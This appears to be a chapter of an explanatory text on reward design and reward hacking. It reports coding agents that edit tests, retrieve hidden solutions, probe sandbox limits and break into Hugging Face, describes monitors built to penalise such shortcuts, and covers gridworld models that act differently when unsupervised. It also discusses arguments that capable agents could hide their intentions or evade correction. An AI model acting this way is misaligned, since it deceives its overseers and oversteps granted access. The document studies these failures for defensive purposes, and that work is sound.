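Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using a gold model as the rater leaves out a further source of error. People sometimes choose an answer that merely looks right, so even a perfect model of their choices would be a flawed reward.

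### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a learned reward went wrong in widely used products. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. An investigation of its verbal habits found that "goblin" had become 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52 percent more common. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced it to "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of answers but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. Goblins were therefore mentioned about 78 times as often in a Nerdy answer as in any other.

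The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared answers to the same training task with and without the words "goblin" and "gremlin". One reward stood out because it tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI examined. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes it as a reward model meant to evoke the Nerdy persona.

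OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without them. The policy had learned a general habit from a reward meant for one setting. OpenAI then trained on some of the model's own answers, which could reinforce the habit. In the training examples for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

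OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added a written instruction to Codex, its coding agent. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and banned mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were unmistakably relevant to the user's request.

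This is a company's account of its own products, and it doesn't include the cleanest test of the cause, which would be to retrain the model without the reward. The comparison on identical tasks is still good evidence that the reward favoured the words. The harm was slight, but it is worrying for developers that no performance measure fell and that people noticed only because "goblin" is a conspicuous word. A reward model that slightly favoured confident claims could train a much more damaging habit without anyone noticing.

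### Rewards from automatic checks

Researchers use the term "verifiable rewards" for rewards that come from checking a final answer in mathematics or running a set of tests on code. One attraction is that a program that compares an answer with the known solution gives no extra credit for irrelevant features, such as mentions of goblins. The other is scale, because once somebody has built a check, it can grade any number of attempts without human raters. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes training a coding model on large numbers of synthesised tasks, each with an environment that can run the model's code.

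The reward itself is often just 1 or 0. *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, shows how designers combine such checks. In most steps, *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives 1 if the program passes every check and 0 otherwise. When the task is to make code faster, the reward is

r = c · v

where c is 1 if the outputs are correct and v is 1 if the speedup exceeds that of a reference solution. Multiplying the two means that a fast program with wrong outputs earns nothing.

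Even this careful formula doesn't penalize an agent for slowing a function down, because it takes the geometric mean of the speedups of individual functions and counts each as at least 1. If an agent makes one function four times faster and leaves another unchanged, the mean is √(4 × 1) = 2. If it instead makes the second function half as fast, that function's speedup still counts as 1, so the mean is still 2.

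Tests also don't measure how the agent reached its result. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that guesses the right answer and invents a justification receives the same reward as one that reasons its way there. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) add in *SWE-RM* that test results often can't distinguish between two attempts that both pass or both fail. If an agent fails all eight attempts at a task, each receives a reward of zero, and the rewards don't show which attempt came closest.

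Running the tests also takes time, which *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes as an important bottleneck in training coding agents. The verifier in *Dockerless* (2026) avoids the test environment by having several agents inspect a proposed fix and answer questions about it, with a known good fix for reference. *Dockerless* reports that training on this verifier's verdicts works about as well as training with test environments. But the verdicts again depend on a model's judgement, which a policy may learn to exploit.

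### When the tests are wrong

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes the experience of Alibaba's Qwen language-model team with different graders. The team wants a grader to be cheap enough for large-scale training, faithful to what the user intends, and robust against a policy that learns to exploit it, but argues that most graders achieve only two of these. Tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover little of the intent. A language model acting as judge is cheap and can consider more of the intent, but a stronger policy can exploit it. Human experts are faithful and robust but too expensive to grade everything.

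The team builds its coding tasks from changes that programmers made to real projects. It restores a project to its state before a repair and keeps the tests that came with the repair. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. This check shows that the tests detect that fix, but they may still reject a different correct fix or accept a faulty one. Some task descriptions referred to private discussions that the agent couldn't see, and some tests required the program to reproduce a typo from the original code.

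Errors like these matter most on hard tasks. Suppose the tests accept 95 percent of correct programs and 10 percent of faulty ones. If 80 of 100 attempts are correct, as on an easy task, 76 correct programs and 2 faulty ones receive the reward. If only 2 of 100 are correct, as on a hard one, about 2 correct programs and 10 faulty ones receive it, so training mostly reinforces faulty programs.

To filter out bad tasks, the Qwen team used an AI agent that reads the description, explores the project and judges whether the tests match the task. When the best version judged that the tests matched, it agreed with human labels about 76 percent of the time, and it found 87 percent of the tasks that people had labelled as matching. *The Verification Horizon* reports that training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three coding benchmarks and made little difference on the third. Tasks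 that the model never solved were also more likely to be defective, so an unsolved task may be flawed rather than merely difficult.

Sound tests can still reward cheating. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. Even so, the agent retrieved an existing solution in 4.3 percent of attempts, and those attempts passed the tests 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent overall. Attempts in which the agent tampered with the tests passed only 47 percent of the time. Tampering may still have helped, because agents may resort to it mainly on tasks they can't solve.

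The team then added a monitor that examined the agent's commands, file accesses and network use, and reduced the reward when they matched a known shortcut. After each stretch of training, another AI reviewer looked for new shortcuts to add to the list. Averaged over three benchmarks, the results were as follows:

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
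| Passed the tests, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes (sum of the two) | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the model that cheated more. The monitor clearly changed the agent's behaviour, but the size of the improvement is less certain. The team used the monitor both to train the model and to count its shortcuts, so any shortcut the monitor missed appears in the table as a legitimate success.

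### Rubrics and AI judges

No simple test can decide whether a web page is pleasant to use. For such tasks, developers write a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model applies one at a time, and combine the results into a score. Breaking the judgement into parts makes it more consistent, but developers must again decide how much weight to give each part. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, a shop's page that fails only the one requiring that customers can pay still scores 0.9, even though nobody can buy anything from it.

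In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team tested rubrics on 671 web-development tasks, with an average of 26 criteria per task covering function, content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. The judge saw the code and pictures of the finished page. It ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91. But it agreed with people on only 34 to 41 percent of 15,698 individual match-ups, though ties may account for part of the disagreement. The match-up agreement is a better guide to how the rubric would work as a reward, because reinforcement learning compares individual answers, while ranking models averages out many errors.

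When the team trained a policy on scores from judges that saw only code and still pictures, the policy raised its scores by writing longer and longer code. The team also tried a judge that operated the page. One model planned clicks and keystrokes, a browser carried them out, and a second model graded the code and recordings of what happened. With this judge, output length stayed stable and test scores rose further. The team also used it to pick the best of four attempts as training examples, which raised a model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84.

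For entire software projects, the team gave the judge still more freedom. An agent turned the specification into a checklist, wrote and ran its own tests, and gave an overall score. Early versions often read the code without running it. Some corrected the code before grading it, or dismissed a failed test as acceptable. With better instructions, the agent picked the best of up to four attempts on 67.4 percent of tasks, up from 57.9 percent. Adding more rules reduced this to 59.6 percent, apparently because the model couldn't follow them all. The team defined the best attempt as the one that did best on the project's original tests, so these figures don't measure whether the agent captured what tests miss, which was the reason for building it.

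The practical gain from this agent was modest. A model trained on 9,139 attempts that the agent approved scored 23.5 on a benchmark, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen attempts. A model trained on all 19,050 attempts, approved or not, scored 24.8.

### Learning from users' replies

The Qwen team considers users the most faithful graders because they know what they wanted. Users rarely give marks, but their replies often show whether they are satisfied, as when someone tells the assistant to undo a change. For *The Verification Horizon*, the team collected 125,528 working sessions between its company's senior engineers and a coding assistant, and had a language model label each reply. Excluding opening requests, 76.6 percent of replies were neutral, 20.0 percent negative and only 3.5 percent positive. People mostly move on to the next request when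 the work is good.

The team used these replies to train the policy directly, making work that users had approved more likely and work they had rejected less likely. It did not train a reward model on them because it expected a stronger policy to exploit the reward model's errors. The policy solved 59.8 percent of the real programming problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, compared with 54.2 percent after ordinary training on the same sessions. On an internal benchmark, the success rate rose from 14.8 to 28.1 percent.

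Discarding the rejected work made the model worse than ordinary training did, so rejected attempts evidently contain useful material. The method needs no separate reward model, but it still relies on a language model to interpret each reply. It also assumes that users can tell good work from bad, which is more plausible for senior engineers than for beginners who can't read the program they asked for.

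*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, and that developers must keep rebuilding their graders. The experiments support this for open-ended programming, where each grader needed repairs. They don't establish it for every task, since winning at chess remains the right objective however strong the player becomes. The Qwen team also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out any program that can decide a non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. But a grader only has to judge the programs it is given.

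### Choosing a reward

Designers need to know how each kind of reward fails and where to look for the failure, because it seldom shows up in the reward itself.

| Reward | Main cost | What it covers | Typical failure | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written formula | The designer's time and repeated training runs | Quantities that sensors or a simulator can report | A loophole or a badly chosen weight | Strange behaviour with a high score, or a bad trip that outscores a good one |
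| Reward model | Thousands of comparisons, then little for each answer | Whatever raters notice, including style | Too much credit for surface features such as length or a favourite word | The score rises while fresh human ratings stall or fall |
| Rubric with an AI judge | Writing the criteria, then running a model on every answer | Qualities that people can put into words | Work that appears to meet the criteria but doesn't | Output grows longer without improving, or people disagree with the judge on individual answers |
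| Tests or exact answers | Building and running the checks | Only the results that the checks examine | A pass without a real solution | New tests fail, or the record of the agent's actions reveals a shortcut |

Every entry in the last column requires something that training didn't use, such as new ratings or a person reading the agent's commands. A designer should set this aside in advance, because a measure is no longer independent once she trains on it.

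Tests are the natural first choice when a computer can check most of what matters, and a rubric or reward model can grade the rest. If the designer adds the scores, with correctness and style each worth half of the reward, a faulty program with perfect style earns 0.5, the same as a correct program with a style score of zero. If she multiplies the scores, the faulty program earns nothing, but so does the correct one. She can avoid both results by giving faulty programs nothing and correct programs 0.5 plus up to 0.5 for style, provided that the tests correctly identify which programs are correct.

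## How exact the reward has to be

A designer can always improve a reward further by adding a term, collecting more comparisons or writing more tests. At some point she has to decide whether this work will ever make the reward safe to maximise, or whether to accept its flaws and start excluding illegitimate gains. Three mathematical results suggest that a reward must be nearly perfect to be safe to maximise, but they rest on strong assumptions, and her decision depends largely on which of those hold for her system.

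### When two rewards never conflict

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a very strict standard. It calls a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. The rewards are unhackable only if no such pair of policies exists.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen, because it never scores one room above two. Wrong weights can be harmless too. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that gives 1 for each is still unhackable. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the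 same proxy becomes hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

This tolerance disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose the proxy leaves out only the kitchen. A policy that always cleans only the attic has a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, has a proxy score of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9. The proxy ranks the worse policy higher, so the pair is hackable.

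The general proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is the sum, over every situation and action, of how often the policy takes that action in that situation times the reward for doing so. We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are those frequencies, and each reward as a slope across the space of points. If two slopes face different ways, some small change in policy raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. Over all stochastic policies, two rewards are therefore unhackable only if one gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. Rescaling a reward or adding potential-based bonuses preserves the ranking, but few other changes do.

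Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help, because small steps in every direction are still possible among them. But Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list of policies, such as all those that never act at random, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs meaningfully from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the small correction that the policies' points must not all lie on one line. Language models, however, normally choose their words at random from a probability distribution, so the finite case doesn't describe them.

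The definition counts every conflict between the proxy and the true reward, however small or unlikely, including cases where the proxy undervalues an excellent policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that these cases matter less, since an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across a solution to climate change. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the standard "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues agree that it may be, and stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. Still, many designers would like a guarantee that a higher-scoring policy is always at least as good as a lower-scoring one, and the theorem rules this out unless their reward ranks policies exactly as the true one does.

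Even with an exact reward, an agent that plans using its own predictions can misjudge which policy is better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, an imperfect model of the world will almost always rank some pair of them wrongly.

### Leaving something out

Designers often leave things they can't measure out of the reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that a person cares about, where more of each is always better. The reward counts only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so eventually an agent can raise one only by lowering another.

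Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The overall value is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers can measure revenue and engagement, so they reward the sum of those two. With invented starting values, optimisation could proceed like this:

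| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy reward | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy works well, because the system shifts resources from plentiful attributes to scarce ones. After the second row, each gain in the proxy lowers the overall value, and the last gain of 0.14 lowers it by 1.86.

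In this example, the damage stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, an agent that fully optimizes any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually drive overall value below any given level. The result requires that a big enough change to the world in any direction be either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each attribute has diminishing returns and increasing it always takes at least some minimum amount of resources.

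This conclusion depends largely on the assumption that attributes compete. An agent has no reason to sacrifice something it can preserve without giving anything else up. So a designer looking for dangerous omissions should start with things that take time, money or effort to protect.

The example also shows that the same reward can be right at one stage and wrong at another. At the start, a unit of resources spent on revenue adds seven times as much value as one spent on diversity. When all four attributes are at 5, a unit adds the same value wherever it is spent, and the designers should stop the agent or change the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that someone who keeps revising the proxy can guarantee improvement until the returns on the most valuable attributes are equal, provided the agent works slowly enough, wastes no resources and allows the revisions. If the agent might waste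 resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy.

### How much information a safe reward needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information about what people want a reward must contain for a very capable agent to maximise it safely. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes and that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. In their example, an agent maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and equipment shuts down to prevent damage. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then modifies the simulator so that its code still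 passes. These changes make a serious blackout much more likely.

An untrained agent wouldn't do this, because it takes skill even to get a change to the software accepted. Marklund and colleagues compare two baselines. An agent that knows nothing is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot with random settings that falls over and stays there. An extremely capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They set a safety threshold between these two levels of performance and prove that, for the agent to stay above it,

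I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL(V ‖ b)

The left side is the number of bits of information the proxy reward r̂ carries about the true reward r*. On the right, V is the safety threshold, and b is the average true value that results from maximising an arbitrary reward, plus half the standard deviation. KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability b. The attainability of an outcome is the average chance that a fully informed agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

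With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.001, the KL factor is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) = 4.48 − 0.50 = 3.98

or about 4 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the reward needs at least about 4 million bits. If the highest attainability is one in ten, the minimum is about 40.

Attainability matters so much because the designer has to fix the reward before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. Fixing the reward is like giving a friend a ranked list of dishes and asking him to order the highest one the restaurant has today. If each dish is available one day in ten, you need about ten good dishes at the top of the list. If each is available one day in a million, you need about a million, and a bad dish near the top could be the one he orders. The reward ranks outcomes in the same way, and a capable agent obtains the highest-ranked one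 it can reach.

Four million bits is only half a megabyte, but a person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit. Learning a reward purely from such choices would therefore take at least four million of them, 40 times the number of labelled pairs in the over-optimisation experiment by Gao and colleagues.

Marklund and colleagues think the requirement is far greater. They suggest that specifying one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that a sufficient list might contain "millions or billions" of outcomes. These are guesses, and they imply an extremely low baseline, b. At a threshold of 0.5, halving b adds about half a bit to the KL factor, so a factor of one terabyte would require halving b about 16 trillion times. The baseline could be that low, since almost every random string of bytes is meaningless. However, many of those bits would describe what an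 ordinary world looks like, and a language model has already learned a good deal about that from its training text.

### Whether good concepts reduce the requirement

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. This is unrealistic, because someone who wants the power to stay on wants it on whether the log file has 5,000 lines or 5,001. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable.

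A second version of the theorem groups similar outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, but the values of different cells are still independent. The bound now depends on how attainable a whole cell is, and a cell may be much easier to reach than any single outcome in it. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping makes little difference, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. In the extreme case where every outcome in a cell is attainable under exactly the same conditions, the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the requirement remains 4 million bits.

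The opposite extreme gives a very different answer. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable with a chance of one in a million, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one is attainable is then

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

and the bound falls to 3.98/0.63, or about 6 bits. Real cases lie somewhere between 6 bits and 4 million. Broad goals such as keeping a power grid running can usually be met in many ways that don't all fail together, so a figure near the lower end seems plausible for them.

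A model with a good concept of what people want already groups related outcomes together. The designer then only has to indicate which of the model's concepts she means, rather than describe a well-run power grid in detail, and 20 bits are enough to pick one concept out of a million. The theorem therefore doesn't show that designing such systems is hopeless.

But a small lower bound doesn't prove that a small amount of information is enough. The model learned its concept from ordinary examples, so the concept is another proxy, as open to over-optimisation as a reward model. If the concept treats the grid's loosened thresholds as equivalent to a real reduction in outages, an objective based on it will count loosening the thresholds as success.

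The theorem is also limited to rewards for outcomes. A designer can instead reward actions, for example by training an agent to imitate a competent engineer, but the agent then loses much of its ability to find solutions that no engineer knows. In a companion theorem, Marklund and colleagues prove that even a reward with little information can be useful if the agent's capability is limited.

### What happened in experiments

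A designer can't learn from theorems about perfect maximisers how often ordinary training runs into trouble. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, carried out an early systematic test using simulated traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and a video game. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards and varied the size of their networks. For five of the nine, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those cases the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour.

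In one traffic simulation, the true goal was to shorten journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. Suppose ten cars would all travel at 25 metres per second after a merge. If one stands still instead and the other nine travel at 30, the average rises to 27, even though the stationary car never arrives.

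The nine cases also suggest that measuring the wrong thing matters more than giving the right things the wrong weights. Four of the proxies had only the wrong weights, and one of these caused true reward to fall as networks grew. The other five measured a different quantity or only part of the situation, and four of these caused such a fall. The sample is small, and Pan and colleagues devised the flaws themselves. Longer training also lowered true reward in one of the cases where larger networks had not. Even so, a designer with limited time would probably do better to check what she is measuring than to fine-tune the weights.

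AI Safety Gridworlds is a set of small grid puzzles from 2017. Most of them give an agent a visible reward and keep a hidden score for what the designers really want. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the puzzles into text for language models. They told each model which symbol represented it and which moves it could make, but not what the goal was.

One puzzle, Absent Supervisor, has a shortcut through a forbidden tile. Taking the shortcut always incurs a penalty in the hidden score, but incurs one in the visible reward only when a supervisor is present. Without special training, GPT-5-mini averaged 28 in visible reward and 13 in hidden score. In another puzzle, Boat Race, an agent should complete laps of a track but can also collect reward by stepping on and off a single arrow.

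Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, these models did badly on both measures and showed no comparable gap between them. Afterwards the gap was large. The approximate results for the two biggest models were:

| Puzzle | Model size | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
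| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race | 7 and 14 billion | 22 | 0 |

Çağatan and Zhao report that the gap in Absent Supervisor narrowed with the largest model, but in these rounded figures it was about 15 at both sizes. They also had to stop the largest model's runs on these two puzzles early because they had limited computing power.

They blame a failure of exploration, arguing that the models were competent enough to find an easy source of reward at once and so never tried anything better. Giving credit for individual steps didn't help, nor did prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves, or a bonus for varied output. But their own results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the visible reward gave the models almost no reason to prefer the intended behaviour, so more exploration could hardly have taught it. In the Boat Race, a larger Qwen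 model completed laps before any training and earned 24 in visible reward, hardly more than the 22 that the trained models earned by stepping back and forth. In Absent Supervisor, the largest trained model had already reached about the highest visible reward available.

When Çağatan and Zhao told one untrained model that its goal was to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, though a version of the model that reasons at length scored 48 without being told. The improvement supports the idea that a few words can convey a lot to a system that already has the right concepts, but Çağatan and Zhao didn't test whether the benefit persists when a model is trained on a flawed reward.

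An exact reward didn't guarantee success. In a puzzle about crossing an island, the visible reward and the hidden score were identical, yet most of the trained models learned to walk into the water. Each step carried a small penalty, so drowning, which ended the episode, scored better than wandering without finding the goal. These puzzles are tiny and most of the models are small, so the results show how such failures can arise, but not how common they are in today's coding agents.

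### Correcting the reward along the way

A designer may not need a precise reward at the outset if she can correct it later. David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable signals such as heart rate, exam results or energy consumption. A neural network would choose and combine the signals to suit the user's goal. If a user asked for help with fitness, the agent's reward might be based on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would then report how satisfied they were, and the network would be adjusted to match.

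This proposal has some theoretical support. The information theorem applies only to rewards that the designer fixes in advance, and Marklund and colleagues themselves suggest continual learning from people as a remedy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee also depends on the designers regularly revising the reward. In their recommendation example, the designers would change the reward when diversity fell to 5, long before it reached zero.

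Steven Byrnes argues against the proposal in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He begins with a simplified version in which the reward depends directly on the fitness signals. An agent could raise the reward by attaching the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. Silver and Sutton could reply that an unhappy user would say so and the reward would then change.

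Byrnes agrees that switching an agent off, editing its reward and trying again works well today. But he argues that an agent that is good enough at planning will anticipate the correction and plan around it, just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch. The agent could hide its intentions until nobody can stop it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, such an agent would break the condition that the person can always change the reward.

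Byrnes also denies that understanding what people want makes an agent care about it. If you see a man queuing for ice cream, you learn what he wants and how to get some yourself, but you don't necessarily wish him well. Byrnes thinks human kindness depends on innate social drives that nobody yet knows how to write as a reward. He is more optimistic about language models, because they learn much of their behaviour by imitating human text, and he accepts their apparent niceness as some evidence that they really are nice.

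The disagreement is about whether people will still be able to correct an agent by the time its errors become dangerous. Silver and Sutton's sketch doesn't show that they will, and Byrnes's forecast concerns agents that nobody has built. User feedback also corrects only the errors that users notice.

### Whether a trained system pursues its reward

The argument so far has assumed that a trained system tries to maximise its reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, challenged this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations in the network led to a rewarded action, and that the network doesn't have to represent the reward or want it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may just learn to put rubbish in bins, and have no interest in seizing control of the device that issues the reward.

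A loophole therefore has no effect on training until the agent happens to exploit it. In the program-repair example, the base policy edited the tests in 0.5 percent of attempts. There is about a 61 percent chance (0.995^100) that 100 independent attempts include no edited tests, in which case training on them wouldn't reinforce the cheat. Over 1,000 attempts, that chance falls to 0.7 percent. Turner's argument is a good reason not to assume that a system will find every flaw in its reward, but it is less reassuring when training is long and the base policy already tries the cheat occasionally.

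The unhackability result doesn't depend on the system's goals, because Skalse and colleagues consider any search that tends to move towards policies with a higher proxy reward, however those policies work internally. Some methods, such as best-of-n sampling, maximise a score directly, even if the model that writes the answers isn't aiming for a high score.

Byrnes accepts that an agent's aims can differ from its reward, but he sees this as a second danger. People may avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though their brains would reward them for taking it. An agent that similarly avoids a reward has, from the designer's viewpoint, acquired a goal of its own. Later rewards may correct that goal, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already copied itself elsewhere or rewritten its reward.

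The gridworld results fit Turner's description of training quite well. The models repeated whatever earned reward early on, and in the island puzzle some settled on drowning, which was far from the best available score, so they had plainly not become perfect reward maximisers. The designers still didn't get the behaviour they wanted. Turner's point therefore implies that a designer assessing a flawed reward has to work out which behaviours the agent is likely to try and which of them the reward will reinforce, as well as which policy would score highest.

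### Deciding whether to keep refining

Refining the reward is worthwhile when one change removes a whole class of errors. In the program-repair example, the grader could test each attempt on new dates, so hard-coded answers would almost never pass. The designer wouldn't have to predict which dates an agent might memorise, and genuine repairs would still score as well as before.

Neither new dates nor a thousand more tests would help if the agent can edit the tests, because its score would no longer depend on the program. The designer could reward the agent for leaving the tests intact, but she would have to decide how many passed tests that is worth. It is simpler to prevent the agent from editing the test files, or to give no credit for a score obtained by changing them.

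## Deciding which gains do not count

Withholding credit for edited tests deals with one illegitimate gain. To find others before the agent does, a designer can ask who or what assigns the reward, what information that grader uses, what it ignores, and what else the agent can access while it works. Each answer may reveal a way for the reward to rise without progress towards the intended goal. The designer then decides, for each one, whether to accept a gain obtained that way.

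### Listing the routes to reward

For an agent that repairs a faulty weekday program, the list might look like this:

| Route to higher reward | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the grader or its inputs | Editing the tests | Grade the program with an untouched copy of the tests |
| Exploiting a gap in the check | Hard-coding the tested weekdays | Try new dates |
| Changing the people who judge | Convincing the owner that a few wrong weekdays are normal | Ask someone who has not dealt with the agent |
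| Causing damage the reward does not record | Deleting the owner's other files to free space | Compare the rest of the computer before and after |
| Acting outside the assigned scope | Copying a repair from a colleague's private folder | Read the record of the agent's actions |

Tampering can affect the grader itself or the information it receives. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the term wireheading for rewriting the reward function's code. In its example, an agent in a grid world earns reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area and loses reward for pushing rocks there, but it can also visit a tile that changes the reward function. Suppose a diamond counts as 1 and a rock as −1, and the agent changes the value of a rock to 1. If it then delivers one diamond and four rocks, the altered function gives 5. Grading the same result with the original function gives −3, which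 exposes the change.

Comparing the reward with what the original function would give doesn't help if the agent has falsified the input, because the original function would give the wrong reward too. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats this as a special case of gaming a reward, in which the function is intact but its input is no longer accurate. A cleaning robot that disables its own vision is an example. To catch this kind of tampering, the designer needs a measurement that the agent can't influence, such as one from a second camera.

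An agent that exploits a gap passes a check that tests too little, without interfering with the grader. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests language-model agents on multi-step tasks, includes cases where an agent skips a required step and fabricates the file it should have produced. It also records attempts to avoid a bad mark by crashing the grader. The benchmark gives no credit for such attempts, but a careless design might. If the designer leaves crashed runs out of the average, an agent that solves half its tasks and crashes the grader on the other half gets a perfect score.

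An agent can cause damage that the reward doesn't record by neglecting things as well as by breaking them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, counts too little effort on unmeasured qualities as a form of reward hacking. For instance, a code repair may pass every test but be too convoluted for any programmer to maintain. The agent has done nothing the designer could forbid, so the designer has to measure readability or accept less of it.

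An agent can also solve the right problem without breaking anything, yet use access or information that nobody gave it. The evaluation organisation METR reported that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, a route the test's designers had not closed off.

### Sorting them

Most cases can be settled by checking whether the gain remains when the goal is measured afresh, whether it comes at someone else's expense, and whether the agent kept to the access its task gave it. Hard-coded weekdays fail on new dates. A broken vase costs its owner money, and a repair copied from a private folder relies on access that nobody granted. How strange the method looks doesn't matter, so AlphaGo's 37th move passes all three checks.

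Whether a gain is legitimate can depend on whose goal counts. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back from battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The rules expressly allowed such swaps, though by Lenat's account players had made them only in desperation. The tactic was welcome to anyone who only wanted to win under the rules, but the tournament's directors thought it made fleets too powerful, and from 1982 they made swapping slower.

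Scope is harder to judge than damage because the same action can be proper in one task and improper in another. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, drew the line at what an engineer could legitimately reach. The study gave eight coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, with three attempts at each. Gui had blocked the network and removed every later version of the code, so the models could not find the official solution anywhere. They could only read and plan. Gui sorted their attempts to find it by severity:

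- Low: looking in the project's records for changes made after the task's starting point.
- High: searching the project's internal storage for material that ordinary work never touches.
- Critical: leaving the project to search the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests, or probing the limits of the test environment.

Nearly every model made such attempts, and they occurred in 18 of the 20 tasks. Gui reported a ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, separately as a baseline. It did something on the list in only one task, when it inspected the software installed on the computer. The task was to fix a project that failed to build because of how it looked for an installed library, so Gui judged the inspection to be ordinary engineering, whereas a fixed list of forbidden commands would have wrongly flagged it.

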